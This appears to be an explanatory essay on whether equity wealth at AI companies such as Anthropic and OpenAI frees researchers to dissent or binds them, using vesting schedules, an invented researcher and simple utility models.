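# Does wealth free AI researchers to dissent, or bind them to their employers?

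## How AI researchers are paid in shares, and what forms dissent takes

The leading AI companies pay their researchers a salary plus shares that are usually worth far more. Shares in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, have risen many times in value within a few years. Researchers at these companies are also among the first to learn what a new AI system can do and where its safeguards fail, so outsiders depend in part on these researchers' willingness to object when they think their employer is taking unacceptable risks. People disagree about whether wealth in shares makes researchers more or less willing to object, and much depends on how and when they can turn their shares into money.

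Salaries matter less to the question than shares, which are harder to replace. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. Someone who resigns gives that up, but a rival laboratory will often pay as much.

### From offer letter to cash

Companies grant shares in several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, the exercise price is $10 and the share is worth $50, so the holder gains $40 by exercising and may owe tax on that gain before selling anything. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually a period of service, and the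 employee pays nothing for it. For years OpenAI used a third form, the profit participation unit, which gave its holder a claim on part of the company's future profits instead of stock. OpenAI replaced these units with ordinary stock when it restructured in 2025.

A hypothetical researcher joins Anthropic on 1 January 2024 with options on 480,000 shares at $1.30 each. That was the average exercise price of the options Anthropic granted that year, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. A quarter of her options vest after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. This schedule copies the hiring grant of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the company's prospectus.

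Vesting is how granted shares become the employee's own as she completes months of service. Nothing vests during the first year, which is called the cliff. If the researcher resigns or Anthropic dismisses her in her eleventh month, she leaves with no shares. If she stays, 120,000 options vest at the end of the year, and another 10,000 vest every month until January 2028. The options that have not yet vested are her unvested equity, which she loses if she leaves.

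In April 2025 OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time employees must work before they receive any shares, from twelve months to six, and that December it abolished the cliff. The change was meant to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested (Fortune, 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, saw it as a way to compete for scarce engineers and doubted that start-ups in general would follow. A new employee at OpenAI who falls out with management in the first year now has less to lose than one whose employer keeps the cliff.

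In January 2026 our researcher receives a refresher grant, an additional award for current employees with its own vesting period. Suppose it is 80,000 restricted stock units that vest quarterly over four years, worth about $1.4 million at Anthropic's year-end share price of $17.66. The grant raises the cost of resigning from $3.9 million, the value of her unvested options, to $5.3 million. It also moves the date when she could leave without forfeiting anything from January 2028 to January 2030.

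Most of Anthropic's units require the company's stock market listing as well as four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A researcher with such units therefore owned no shares from them before the listing, however long she had served. If she left before the listing, whether she kept the units she had already served for would depend on the wording of her award.

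The researcher owns her vested equity, but she can't sell it on a public market until the company lists. Until then, the main way to sell is a tender offer, in which the company lets holders sell shares to it or to chosen investors at a set price. OpenAI had held at least eight tender offers by June 2026, according to The Information, as cited in Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Anthropic's first, in 2025, was open to current and former staff with two years' service, who could sell up to a fifth of their shares, up to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic completed another in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and former employees were again among the sellers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If the one-fifth limit still applied,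 the researcher could sell 54,000 of her 270,000 vested shares and clear about $1.3 million before tax.

A company that organises a share sale can decide who may take part, which gives it power over former employees. Many option agreements give employees who leave only a few months to exercise their options. In that time they must pay the exercise price, and often tax on a gain they haven't yet received in cash, or let the options lapse.

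Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Existing holders usually may not sell for three to six months after a listing, a period called a lock-up, but Anthropic staggered its restrictions. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the annual results for 2026, with later releases during 2027. The first release covered former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so resigning did not in itself forfeit that chance to sell. After the early selling windows, most staff must fix the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, many of them 60 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule guards against insider trading, but it also prevents an employee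 who decides to speak out within days from selling her remaining shares first.

The table shows the invented researcher's position at each of these stages. Values are before tax and after subtracting the exercise price, at share prices of $17.66, $25.91 and $83. The April row excludes 5,000 units for which she had met the service requirement but which still depended on the listing.

| Point in time | Kept on leaving | Lost on leaving |
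|---|---|---|
| December 2024, just before the cliff ends | Nothing | 480,000 options |
| January 2025, cliff over | 120,000 options | 360,000 options |
| January 2026, just after the refresher grant | 240,000 options ($3.9 million) | 240,000 options and 80,000 units ($5.3 million) |
| April 2026, after the tender offer | $1.3 million in cash and 216,000 options ($5.3 million) | 210,000 options and 75,000 units ($7.1 million) |
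| November 2026, at the listing | The same cash, 286,000 options and 15,000 shares ($24.6 million) | 140,000 options and 65,000 units ($16.8 million) |

During 2026, the number of shares she would forfeit by leaving fell by more than a third, but their total value tripled because the share price rose faster than her shares vested.

### How much researchers hold

The best figure for OpenAI is its average share-based pay for 2025, which was $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). That is the highest average of any large technology start-up in recent history. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary suggest an even higher average. They show 110 staff, £87 million in salaries and £168 million in share-based pay for 2025, which Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* calculates as over £1.5 million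 in shares each. These figures are accounting costs, which record the value of the awards under accounting rules and exclude any later rise. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between October 2025 and March 2026 alone.

Anthropic's prospectus discloses employees' total holdings but no typical grant. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* calculates that the options and units are worth about $232 billion at the listing price, an average of nearly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The invented researcher, with about $41 million still in shares, is close to that mean, but most of her colleagues hold less. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each and about 5,100 held more than $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Sacra, a research firm,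 counted only vested equity, at a slightly lower share price, and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had $1 million or more. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify either. The gap between 5,100 and 2,800 is what one would expect if a large part of the workforce holds most of its wealth in unvested shares.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of those on the payroll when it listed had worked there for less than two years. On a four-year schedule, more than half of their first grant was still unvested. VCCircle reported that $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's options had vested by the end of September 2026. Staff had earned a much smaller share of their restricted stock units, which numbered over a billion. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have booked $2.9 billion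 of cost for work already done and $23.7 billion for work still to come, which suggests that staff had earned only about a ninth of the units.

Exame (2026) wrote in August that an employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 would have about $23 million on paper, before dilution and limits on selling. Exame gave no source, and the figure can't be traced to one. It has the right order of magnitude but is too high. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to about $965 billion, a factor of roughly 240, which would turn $100,000 into $24 million. But a valuation also grows when a company issues new shares to investors, so each existing share rises by less than the valuation does. Exercise prices give a better check. Options that Anthropic had granted by the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so $100,000 worth at that price was about 192,000 options.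 At the listing price of $83, they would have brought a gain of roughly $16 million, even though the company was then valued well above its August level.

### Secure wealth and wealth at stake

A headline figure for someone's fortune combines secure wealth, which makes dissent easier, with wealth at stake, which makes it harder. Secure wealth is money the employer can no longer take away, such as cash from shares already sold. Wealth at stake is what a person could lose by dissenting. It includes unvested shares, as well as vested shares that the company might cancel or bar from sale, or that might fall in price because of what the person discloses.

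Suppose the researcher sells the permitted tenth of her vested holding at the listing price. She then has about $3.8 million in secure wealth, including the money from the tender offer, and about $39 million at stake. Few people would think the $3.8 million limits her freedom, but the possible loss of $39 million would matter to most. If the price holds and she sells everything allowed after the annual results, her secure wealth grows to about $12 million, with no change in her job or opinions. The sums at stake are upper limits, because how much of her vested stock she could actually lose depends on her contracts and on how willing the company is to use them.

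The risk also depends on the form of dissent. An employee who objects internally, in a meeting or a memo to the board, stays in her job and keeps vesting. She risks her unvested equity, because the company may dismiss her, and her next refresher grant, because managers she has annoyed may help decide it. Her vested shares are normally safe.

A researcher who resigns quietly in protest forfeits unvested equity but usually keeps vested shares, and has a limited time to exercise any vested options. This is the hardest form of dissent to study because outsiders can't distinguish such a researcher from one who leaves for a better offer.

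Someone who resigns publicly and explains why loses the same unvested equity and also puts her unsold vested shares at risk. The company may exclude her from the next tender offer or, if her contract allows it, cancel those shares, and her warning may lower their price. Dnews' *OpenAI* reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, when the company was preparing to go public, and voiced serious concern that humans could lose control of advanced AI systems.

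An employee who publicly criticises the company risks both vested and unvested shares, while someone who left long ago has only vested shares to lose. Former employees may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticise the company, and breaking it can give the company grounds to act against them.

A report to a regulator may stay confidential, in which case the reporter loses nothing at first. If the employer learns who made it, the reporter risks dismissal and the loss of unvested shares, though laws against retaliation protect some reports. An official investigation can also lower the share price more than a newspaper article would, reducing the value of the reporter's vested shares. None of these forms of dissent directly reduces secure wealth, but a lawsuit can.

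There are three competing views of how wealth from shares affects researchers' conduct. The first is that it frees them, because someone with enough secure money can resign, speak out or pay for independent work without fearing for their livelihood. The second is that it binds them, because unvested grants, threats to vested shares and limits on selling make dissent extremely expensive. The third is that money has less effect on who speaks out than loyalty to colleagues, standing in the field and belief in the company's purpose.

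The same facts can fit more than one motive. Few people leave Anthropic. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, attributed this partly to money, since staff understood what they would give up by leaving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that many of his employees turned down far larger offers from Meta (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). That sounds more like conviction, but it could also be a good bet on Anthropic's shares. The company itself seems unsure which motive its recruits have. Fore relayed a report from Axios that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote afterwards that they had answered honestly and would not be happy.

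## The argument that wealth frees researchers to dissent

An employee who objects to what her company is doing may lose her job and her income. If she already has enough money to live on for life, that threat is much weaker, and she can say what she thinks. This freedom depends on how secure her wealth is, not on how large it is on paper.

The argument reasonably assumes that dissent puts money at risk. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter accusing the company of racing recklessly to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke out even though OpenAI had at first attached conditions to his equity, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor.

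The argument also assumes that the same loss matters less to someone who has more money left afterward. For a researcher with $200,000 in the bank, losing $2 million means losing the money for a home in San Francisco, where a typical one sold for $1.7 million in October 2026, according to Redfin figures in Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. A researcher with $10 million in the bank could still buy that home after the same loss.

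The remaining assumption is that people speak more readily when they have less to fear. This is the least certain part of the argument, because people also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to money, and only studies of what insiders did can settle it. But the argument doesn't require wealth to give anyone a motive to dissent, as long as some researchers already have one and hold back because of what they could lose.

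Some evidence suggests that such researchers exist. More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter warning that development could outrun control, according to The Next Web. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). If he is right, though, his remark also counts against the argument, because executives and senior researchers tend to be rich already. If money were enough to free people, they should have less need than anyone to soften their language.

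### Who makes the argument

Commentators on the industry often come close to arguing that wealth frees researchers to dissent. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) wrote that competition for staff had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given top researchers "enormous leverage over their employers". She described researchers who openly criticise company strategy online and credited them with results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had attacked. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

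It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions followed from what it saw in its own technology, and her sources added that executives were adapting to a political backlash. The leverage Curi describes also comes mainly from scarcity. A company that can't replace a researcher will put up with a lot from her, even if she has no savings. High pay is a sign of that power, and becomes a separate source of freedom only once she has built up wealth of her own.

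In an article about hiring and keeping staff, The Next Web argued that when every laboratory can pay millions, pay no longer separates committed staff from those who came for the money, and employers can influence staff only through a sense of mission. The same reasoning applies to dissent, because a company that can't keep people by paying them will also struggle to silence them by threatening their pay.

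Sarah Chieng makes the most sweeping claim about the new wealth, writing that a person can "join the right company at 22 and become effectively post-economic". The economist Noah Smith quotes her in Noahpinion's *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*. Someone in that position no longer needs to earn a living, as the argument requires. But neither Chieng nor Smith says that such people will criticise their employers. Both are more interested in how sudden fortunes affect ambition and society.

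Some researchers have said they would give up their shares for safety. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would do the same. He may well mean it, but the trade is hypothetical. He also gave fear as his reason and did not mention having enough money already, so his statement fits the view that belief matters more than wealth at least as well as it fits the view that wealth frees researchers to dissent.

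Coxon's situation was closer to the one the argument describes. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had no power over those shares, so they protected him from it much like secure wealth would. Researchers who move between laboratories can gain this protection without selling any shares, but it doesn't protect them from the company that issued the shares, and Coxon criticised OpenAI too. In his interview with Axios, however, he stressed that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Having no wealth at stake in the company would free a poor researcher just as much.

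### A simple model

The second assumption, that a loss matters less to someone with more left over, can be put into numbers. Let W be a researcher's secure wealth and S her wealth at stake. If she keeps quiet she has W + S, and if she dissents and loses everything at stake she has W. Suppose that her well-being rises with the natural logarithm of her wealth, an idea that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of well-being, about 0.69, whether she goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million. Her loss from dissent is

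ln(W + S) − ln(W) = ln((W + S)/W).

A recent hire with $0.2 million in secure wealth and $2 million at stake would lose about 91% of her wealth if she gave up the $2 million. A veteran with $10 million in secure wealth and the same amount at stake would lose about 17%. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, the recent hire's loss of well-being is ln(2.2/0.2), or 2.40, and the veteran's is ln(12/10), or 0.18. The recent hire's loss is about 13 times as large.

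The size of the gap depends on the logarithm. Economists sometimes assume that well-being levels off faster as wealth grows, for example by making it rise with −1/W, and the recent hire's loss is then about 270 times the veteran's. There would be no gap if every dollar mattered equally to everyone. The veteran loses less well-being under any assumption in which extra money matters less to richer people, and few people doubt that it does.

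The argument requires secure wealth that is large relative to the wealth at stake, because only the ratio of S to W affects the formula's result. The veteran is freer because her secure wealth is 50 times the recent hire's while her wealth at stake is no larger. Anthropic's listing produced few people like her. Antena 3, relaying a CNN story, put the number of employees with more than $10 million in shares at up to 2,800. But under the first-day limit on sales, an employee needed about $100 million in shares eligible for sale to raise $10 million in cash before tax, and only the richest 600 or so held that much in total. Anyone who raised that amount still had about $90 million in the company. The veteran better represents someone who has sold nearly everything, or who made her money at a previous employer.

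Secure wealth also depends more on when people joined than on how senior they are. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that a junior employee who arrived in 2023 or 2024 would probably do significantly better than a senior one who arrived in early 2026. Benson's breakdown, reproduced by Smith, assumes a valuation of $2 trillion, which is higher than the one Anthropic reached at its listing. At that valuation, the roughly 940 people hired by the end of 2024 would average more than $100 million each, and the 3,000 or so hired in 2026 would hold $10 million to $20 million each. If wealth frees people to dissent, it will free a junior engineer hired in 2023 well before the head of a safety team who joined this year.

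### What the model leaves out

The model treats the loss as certain, but often the company does nothing in response to dissent. If there is a one in ten chance that dissent costs a researcher her $2 million, the expected loss falls to 0.24 for the recent hire and 0.02 for the veteran. The ratio is unchanged, but a small enough risk may no longer deter even the recent hire. An 8% chance of losing the money is about as bad for the recent hire as a certain loss is for the veteran. The odds also vary between researchers, because a company will hesitate longer to dismiss one of the scarce researchers Curi describes than someone it can replace within a month.

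The calculation also omits future earnings, which matter a great deal to young people with rare skills. If both researchers could still earn $5 million elsewhere after a falling-out, and that sum is counted as part of W, the recent hire's loss drops from 2.40 to 0.33, and the veteran's only from 0.18 to 0.13. Good job prospects therefore give the recent hire most of the protection that savings would, unless other laboratories shun her for speaking out.

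Many researchers doubt that their prospects will last. Exame reports that some are hurrying to secure their finances because they expect AI systems to take over part of the work of developing new models, which would make their own skills less rare. A researcher who had recently left a leading AI company told CNN much the same about staff bargaining power, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces. If they are right, researchers who want to dissent will need savings more, because another well-paid job will be harder to find. But the same fear also gives them a reason to stay and earn as much as they can while their skills are still highly paid.

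Spending can also rise with wealth. The Free Press' *What the New AI Millionaires Are Spending It On* quotes a laboratory researcher in his late twenties who expected to make tens of millions of dollars from a listing and wanted a house on each coast and a flat in Paris. Suppose the veteran has committed $8 million of her $10 million to that sort of life and thinks only of what remains. Losing $2 million then takes her from $4 million to $2 million, a loss of 0.69, nearly four times the original figure. A researcher who lives as she did before the money arrived keeps much more of the freedom it can buy.

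Even plenty of secure wealth doesn't stop people from wanting more. At Stanford in November 2026, a professor asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares, and he replied, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He agreed that it was blood money and that giving it up might strengthen his case, but he didn't think donating it would change anything. The logarithmic model allows for this, since well-being keeps rising with wealth in that model.

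The model's largest omission is what a researcher hopes to achieve by dissenting. It measures only what the researcher stands to lose. It also doesn't distinguish between dissenting and leaving, though a person with $10 million can retire or start a company as easily as write an open letter. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. If the most worried employees leave quietly, wealth will have reduced dissent inside the company without adding any outside it.

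### Judges and professors

The idea that people need financial security to speak freely is much older than the AI industry. In *The Federalist Papers No. 79* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed American Constitution's rules on judges' pay by arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He wrote that judges who relied on the legislature for occasional grants of money could never be fully independent of it. The Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts for life during good behaviour and forbids Congress to cut their pay while they serve. Academic tenure has a similar purpose. In 1940 the American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Colleges defended it as a means to freedom in teaching and research and to a reasonable degree of economic security.

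Hamilton's remark supports the general principle, but he ranked a fixed income second to permanency in office, which wealth can't provide. A judge who rules against the government keeps his seat, and a tenured professor who attacks her university keeps her laboratory, so both can go on objecting for decades. An AI researcher who is fired loses access to her employer's unreleased models and internal test results, however rich she is. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said that they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi read this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Savings might make such a dismissal bearable, but they can't restore the access that made the employee's objections well informed, and what she knows may be out of date within months.

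Pay in shares is also quite unlike a judge's salary. A judge earns the same whichever side wins, and American federal judges must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it. But when a researcher judges whether her employer's new model is safe, most of her wealth may depend on its release. Refresher grants closely resemble the occasional grants that Hamilton objected to, because the employer decides each time whether to make another and how large it should be.

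Secure wealth, unlike tenure, still protects a researcher who resigns in protest, because she can explain her reasons in public and live on her savings. The argument that wealth frees researchers to dissent is therefore stronger for those willing to resign than for those who want to stay. Coxon was unsure that leaving Anthropic was the right choice. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research, and that he might return to an AI laboratory.

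## The argument that wealth binds researchers to their employers

A researcher with $10 million in the bank can afford to lose her job, but she may still keep quiet if speaking out could cost her another $100 million. People who think wealth binds researchers accept that savings make dissent easier, but argue that shares in an AI company often gain value faster than employees can sell them, so a researcher can have more to lose as she gets richer.

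In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl pointed out that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so almost anyone whose job is to raise the alarm "risks personally losing huge sums of money" by doing it. This applies even to a researcher who already believes the danger is real and is deciding whether to act. Money might also distort how such people judge the risk, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

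Others, including Andrew Benson of Hill and Dario Amodei, have noticed the pull of the shares without drawing conclusions about dissent. According to Fortune, Amodei has worried that such large sums could make it harder to keep employees who are genuinely committed to the company's mission. People who stay for the money may still object loudly in meetings.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed this partly to the company's commercial prospects, which made their equity worth millions of dollars. The employees defied their own board, but in a way that protected their shares. Loyalty to Altman would have led them to make the same threat, so we can't tell from this episode how much the money mattered.

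### Savings and stakes that grow together

In the logarithmic model, an early employee with $10 million in secure wealth and $100 million at stake would lose ln(110/10), or 2.40, by dissenting. The recent hire with $0.2 million saved and $2 million at stake would also lose 2.40, because dissent would cost each of them ten-elevenths of her wealth. On this measure, the early employee is no freer to dissent than the recent hire, despite having 50 times the savings.

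At least 400 early Anthropic hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Hill's estimate is 600. An employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once the options vested, according to a New York Times analysis in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*.

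A researcher's stake can outgrow her savings because the value of unsold shares follows the price, while cash from an earlier sale does not. The invented researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 had $1.3 million in cash after the tender offer of April 2026 and about $12.4 million in unsold options and units. Losing all of these would have been a loss of about 2.3 on the logarithmic scale. By the listing, she still had $1.3 million in cash, but her unsold holding was worth $41 million and the potential loss had risen to about 3.5, so she had more reason to keep quiet even though she was three times as rich. Selling the permitted tenth of her vested holding on the first day would reduce the figure to about 2.4, roughly the same as the recent hire's.

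These figures are upper limits. If she lost only her unvested shares, her loss at the listing would be 0.5 instead of 3.5, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on whether the company can make her lose her vested shares too.

A more basic objection to the logarithm is that spending needs level off. After losing $100 million, the early employee still has $10 million, enough for a house and decades without a job. The recent hire has $200,000 left. The two losses are equal under the logarithm, which seems odd. If well-being rises with −1/W instead, the recent hire's loss is 50 times the early employee's.

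The new millionaires' spending habits give this objection some support. *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports a September 2026 Wall Street Journal finding that newly rich AI workers had little interest in watches or art. It also relays a former OpenAI employee's comment that the luxury his ex-colleagues mentioned most after selling shares was an espresso machine. According to the introduction to her interview in *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, Verge reporter Hayden Field also thinks that people working on AI are not desperate for more money.

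But people who spend little may still want a lot of money. Many of these employees work such long hours that they have no time to shop, and they do buy property and invest in start-ups. Huxiu also reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its scheme for matching donations of shares. If an employee plans to give her fortune away, her need for money doesn't level off, since a second $50 million can pay for about as many malaria nets or research posts as the first. She could keep quiet for the sake of the money and believe she was being generous.

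### A fortune in one company

Anthropic's employees depend on one company for both their salaries and most of their wealth, so an employee whose criticism damages the company bears part of the loss. If the share price fell 1% below the listing price, the hypothetical researcher would lose about $420,000, which is more than a year's base pay for many engineers. Her colleagues would lose an average of about $440,000 each, and she would have to face them at work.

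Yet one unhelpful statement rarely has a detectable effect on a company's valuation. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17 amid a broad market sell-off, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The invented researcher would have lost about $7 million on paper that day without any criticism of the company. Two months after Jacob Coxon's widely reported resignation, Anthropic priced its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had first set. The shares might have fetched more if he hadn't resigned, but his resignation clearly didn't ruin his former colleagues.

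Suppose the model's invented researcher has sold her first tenth and would keep all her other shares whatever she said, so criticizing her employer could hurt her only by lowering the share price. Her criticism would have to lower the price by about 18% to hurt her as much as losing $2 million hurts the veteran who has $10 million saved.

A group of employees could do more damage. Low (2026) relayed a prediction that resignations would begin to show up in valuations if they affected how well a company's models worked. Coxon told his Stanford audience that the laboratories pay lip service to slowing down because they fear a mass exodus, according to NDTV. This exposes a weakness in the reply about valuations, which should reassure mainly employees who expect to achieve little. An open letter that everyone ignores won't lower the value of its signatories' shares, but one that leads a regulator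 to block a release might cost them a fortune.

Even then, if 500 colleagues are going to sign the letter anyway, one more signature will add little to the fall in price. Concentrated holdings should therefore deter the letter's organiser much more than the last person to sign it.

A worried employee can also give away some of her shares. According to Mint, employees hired before 17 May 2024 may pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company matches the gift three to one. Pledged shares no longer make the donor richer when the price rises, but they do make her chosen charity richer, and the match multiplies the effect. A donor who cares about the charity therefore still has a reason to protect the price.

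Coxon kept his OpenAI shares and criticised the company anyway. He hasn't disclosed how many he holds, so outsiders can't tell whether he was risking most of his wealth or a small part of it.

One commenter on Scholl's post favoured paying evaluators in cash, but described what he thought was the strongest objection. An evaluator who owns shares is more credible when she does something that lowers their value, because she loses money by doing it. Another participant thought this was backwards, since a company should respond to the estimated risk and not to what the estimate cost the person who gave it. If both have a point, pay in shares makes warnings more convincing but rarer, and the added credibility doesn't help when an evaluator stays silent.

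Paying staff in cash instead of equity would be expensive but possible. A commenter in the same discussion estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 engineers would cost about $600 million a year at 2024 pay. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks.

### Permission to sell

Selling shares reduces an employee's stake and adds to their savings, but the employer controls much of the timing. In Sacra's *Employee Liquidity in Private Companies*, Matthew Moore, head of design at the scooter company Lime, describes the result at Uber before its listing. He says unhappy employees felt forced to keep working there because leaving could cost them the value of their equity.

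The limit on sales alone can determine how much an employee loses by dissenting. Suppose her whole fortune began as her employer's shares, and she has been able to sell a fraction f of it. If the share price holds steady, her loss from dissent is ln(1/f), whatever the size of the fortune. The loss is 2.30 if she has sold a tenth and 0.80 if she has sold 45%. A company that allows only small sales therefore keeps the loss from dissent large without threatening anyone, and perhaps without intending to.

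However, limits on selling shares in a listed company expire, and employees can then sell vested shares on the open market like any other holder. Anthropic's staff seem keen to do so. Huxiu wrote that, according to their financial advisers, many expressed great confidence in the company but still wanted cash soon because they feared swings in the price. The shares had already dropped below $83 within three trading days. Employees who sell for such reasons gain some freedom to dissent, even if that was not their aim.

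### Losses measured against expectations

Bernoulli's logarithm depends only on how much money a person has. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now or what they expected to have. They found that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size, which they called loss aversion. In a 1992 paper they estimated, from the choices of 25 graduate students, that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

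After her first sale, the invented researcher can keep quiet and have about $43 million, or dissent and, at worst, be left with about $4 million. If she still compares her wealth with what she had when she joined in January 2024, the difference is a large gain that she would forgo. But it is a loss if she now thinks of the $43 million as hers, and by the 1992 estimates it then weighs more than twice as much. Kahneman and Tversky's students were choosing between hypothetical gambles worth a few hundred dollars at most, so the multiple shouldn't be taken literally for sums like these, but it is easier to believe that the loss would weigh more than the forgone gain.

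A rising share price can therefore raise the sum that feels sufficient, even when an employee's needs haven't changed. Someone who once planned to leave as soon as she had $5 million may, by the time she has it, own shares worth $40 million and see having only $5 million as a disaster.

This argument holds only if her reference point follows the share price, which it may not. In the year before the 2024 recruits joined, Anthropic had made only about $41 million in sales, and it had attracted few well-known venture investors, as Weinberg recalled. Some of those recruits presumably still think of most of their fortune as luck, which makes it easier to give up. Someone hired in 2026 knew roughly what the shares were worth when she accepted her offer, and may have counted them as pay from the start. If so, loss aversion binds recent hires more tightly than early ones, even though the early ones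 have far more to lose.

A fall in the share price doesn't clearly free employees to dissent. Kahneman and Tversky found that people facing losses tend to gamble on recovering them. An employee disappointed by the first week of trading might sell her shares and speak her mind, or she might stay and wait for the price to return to $111.50.

### The ratio of wealth at stake to secure wealth

The table compares five people by the ratio of their wealth at stake to their secure wealth, and shows their losses under both assumptions about well-being. The founder's row uses a remaining stake of $20 billion and the roughly $280 million that each of Anthropic's seven founders raised by selling shares at the listing.

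| Person | Secure wealth | Wealth at stake | Ratio | Loss, logarithmic | Loss with −1/W (recent hire = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire | $0.2 million | $2 million | 10 | 2.40 | 100 |
| Veteran | $10 million | $2 million | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Early employee | $10 million | $100 million | 10 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Invented researcher after her first sale | $3.8 million | $39 million | 10 | 2.42 | 5 |
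| Founder | $280 million | $20 billion | 71 | 4.28 | 0.1 |

Hardly anyone would believe that a founder with $280 million in cash is less free than a recent hire with $200,000, so the logarithm must exaggerate how strongly wealth binds the very richest. The logarithm is more plausible for the hypothetical researcher, who has enough to live on but would still care about $39 million.

On both views, the veteran can speak freely because her ratio is low. The views differ on people such as the early employee, who have a high ratio but also comfortable savings. She would have to sell $45 million of shares before tax to bring her ratio down to 1, at which dissent would cost her half her wealth, and about $82 million to match the veteran's ratio. If the share price doubled after the smaller sale, her ratio would rise again to 2. On the logarithmic measure, wealth frees her only while sales increase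 her savings by a larger percentage than rising prices and new grants increase her stake.

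## The argument that loyalty, status and belief matter more than money

Both arguments about wealth treat dissent as a financial decision. People who think loyalty, status and belief matter more doubt that many researchers decide that way, and expect that most would act the same with half or twice the money.

In posts from June 2026, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, asked employees of AI laboratories how much wealth and prestige they would need in order to leave. He said the answer was usually either what they already had or always more than they had. Employees who already have enough could leave today, so something else must be keeping them, and those who always want more will never feel free. If Ngo is right, making either group richer won't change what they do.

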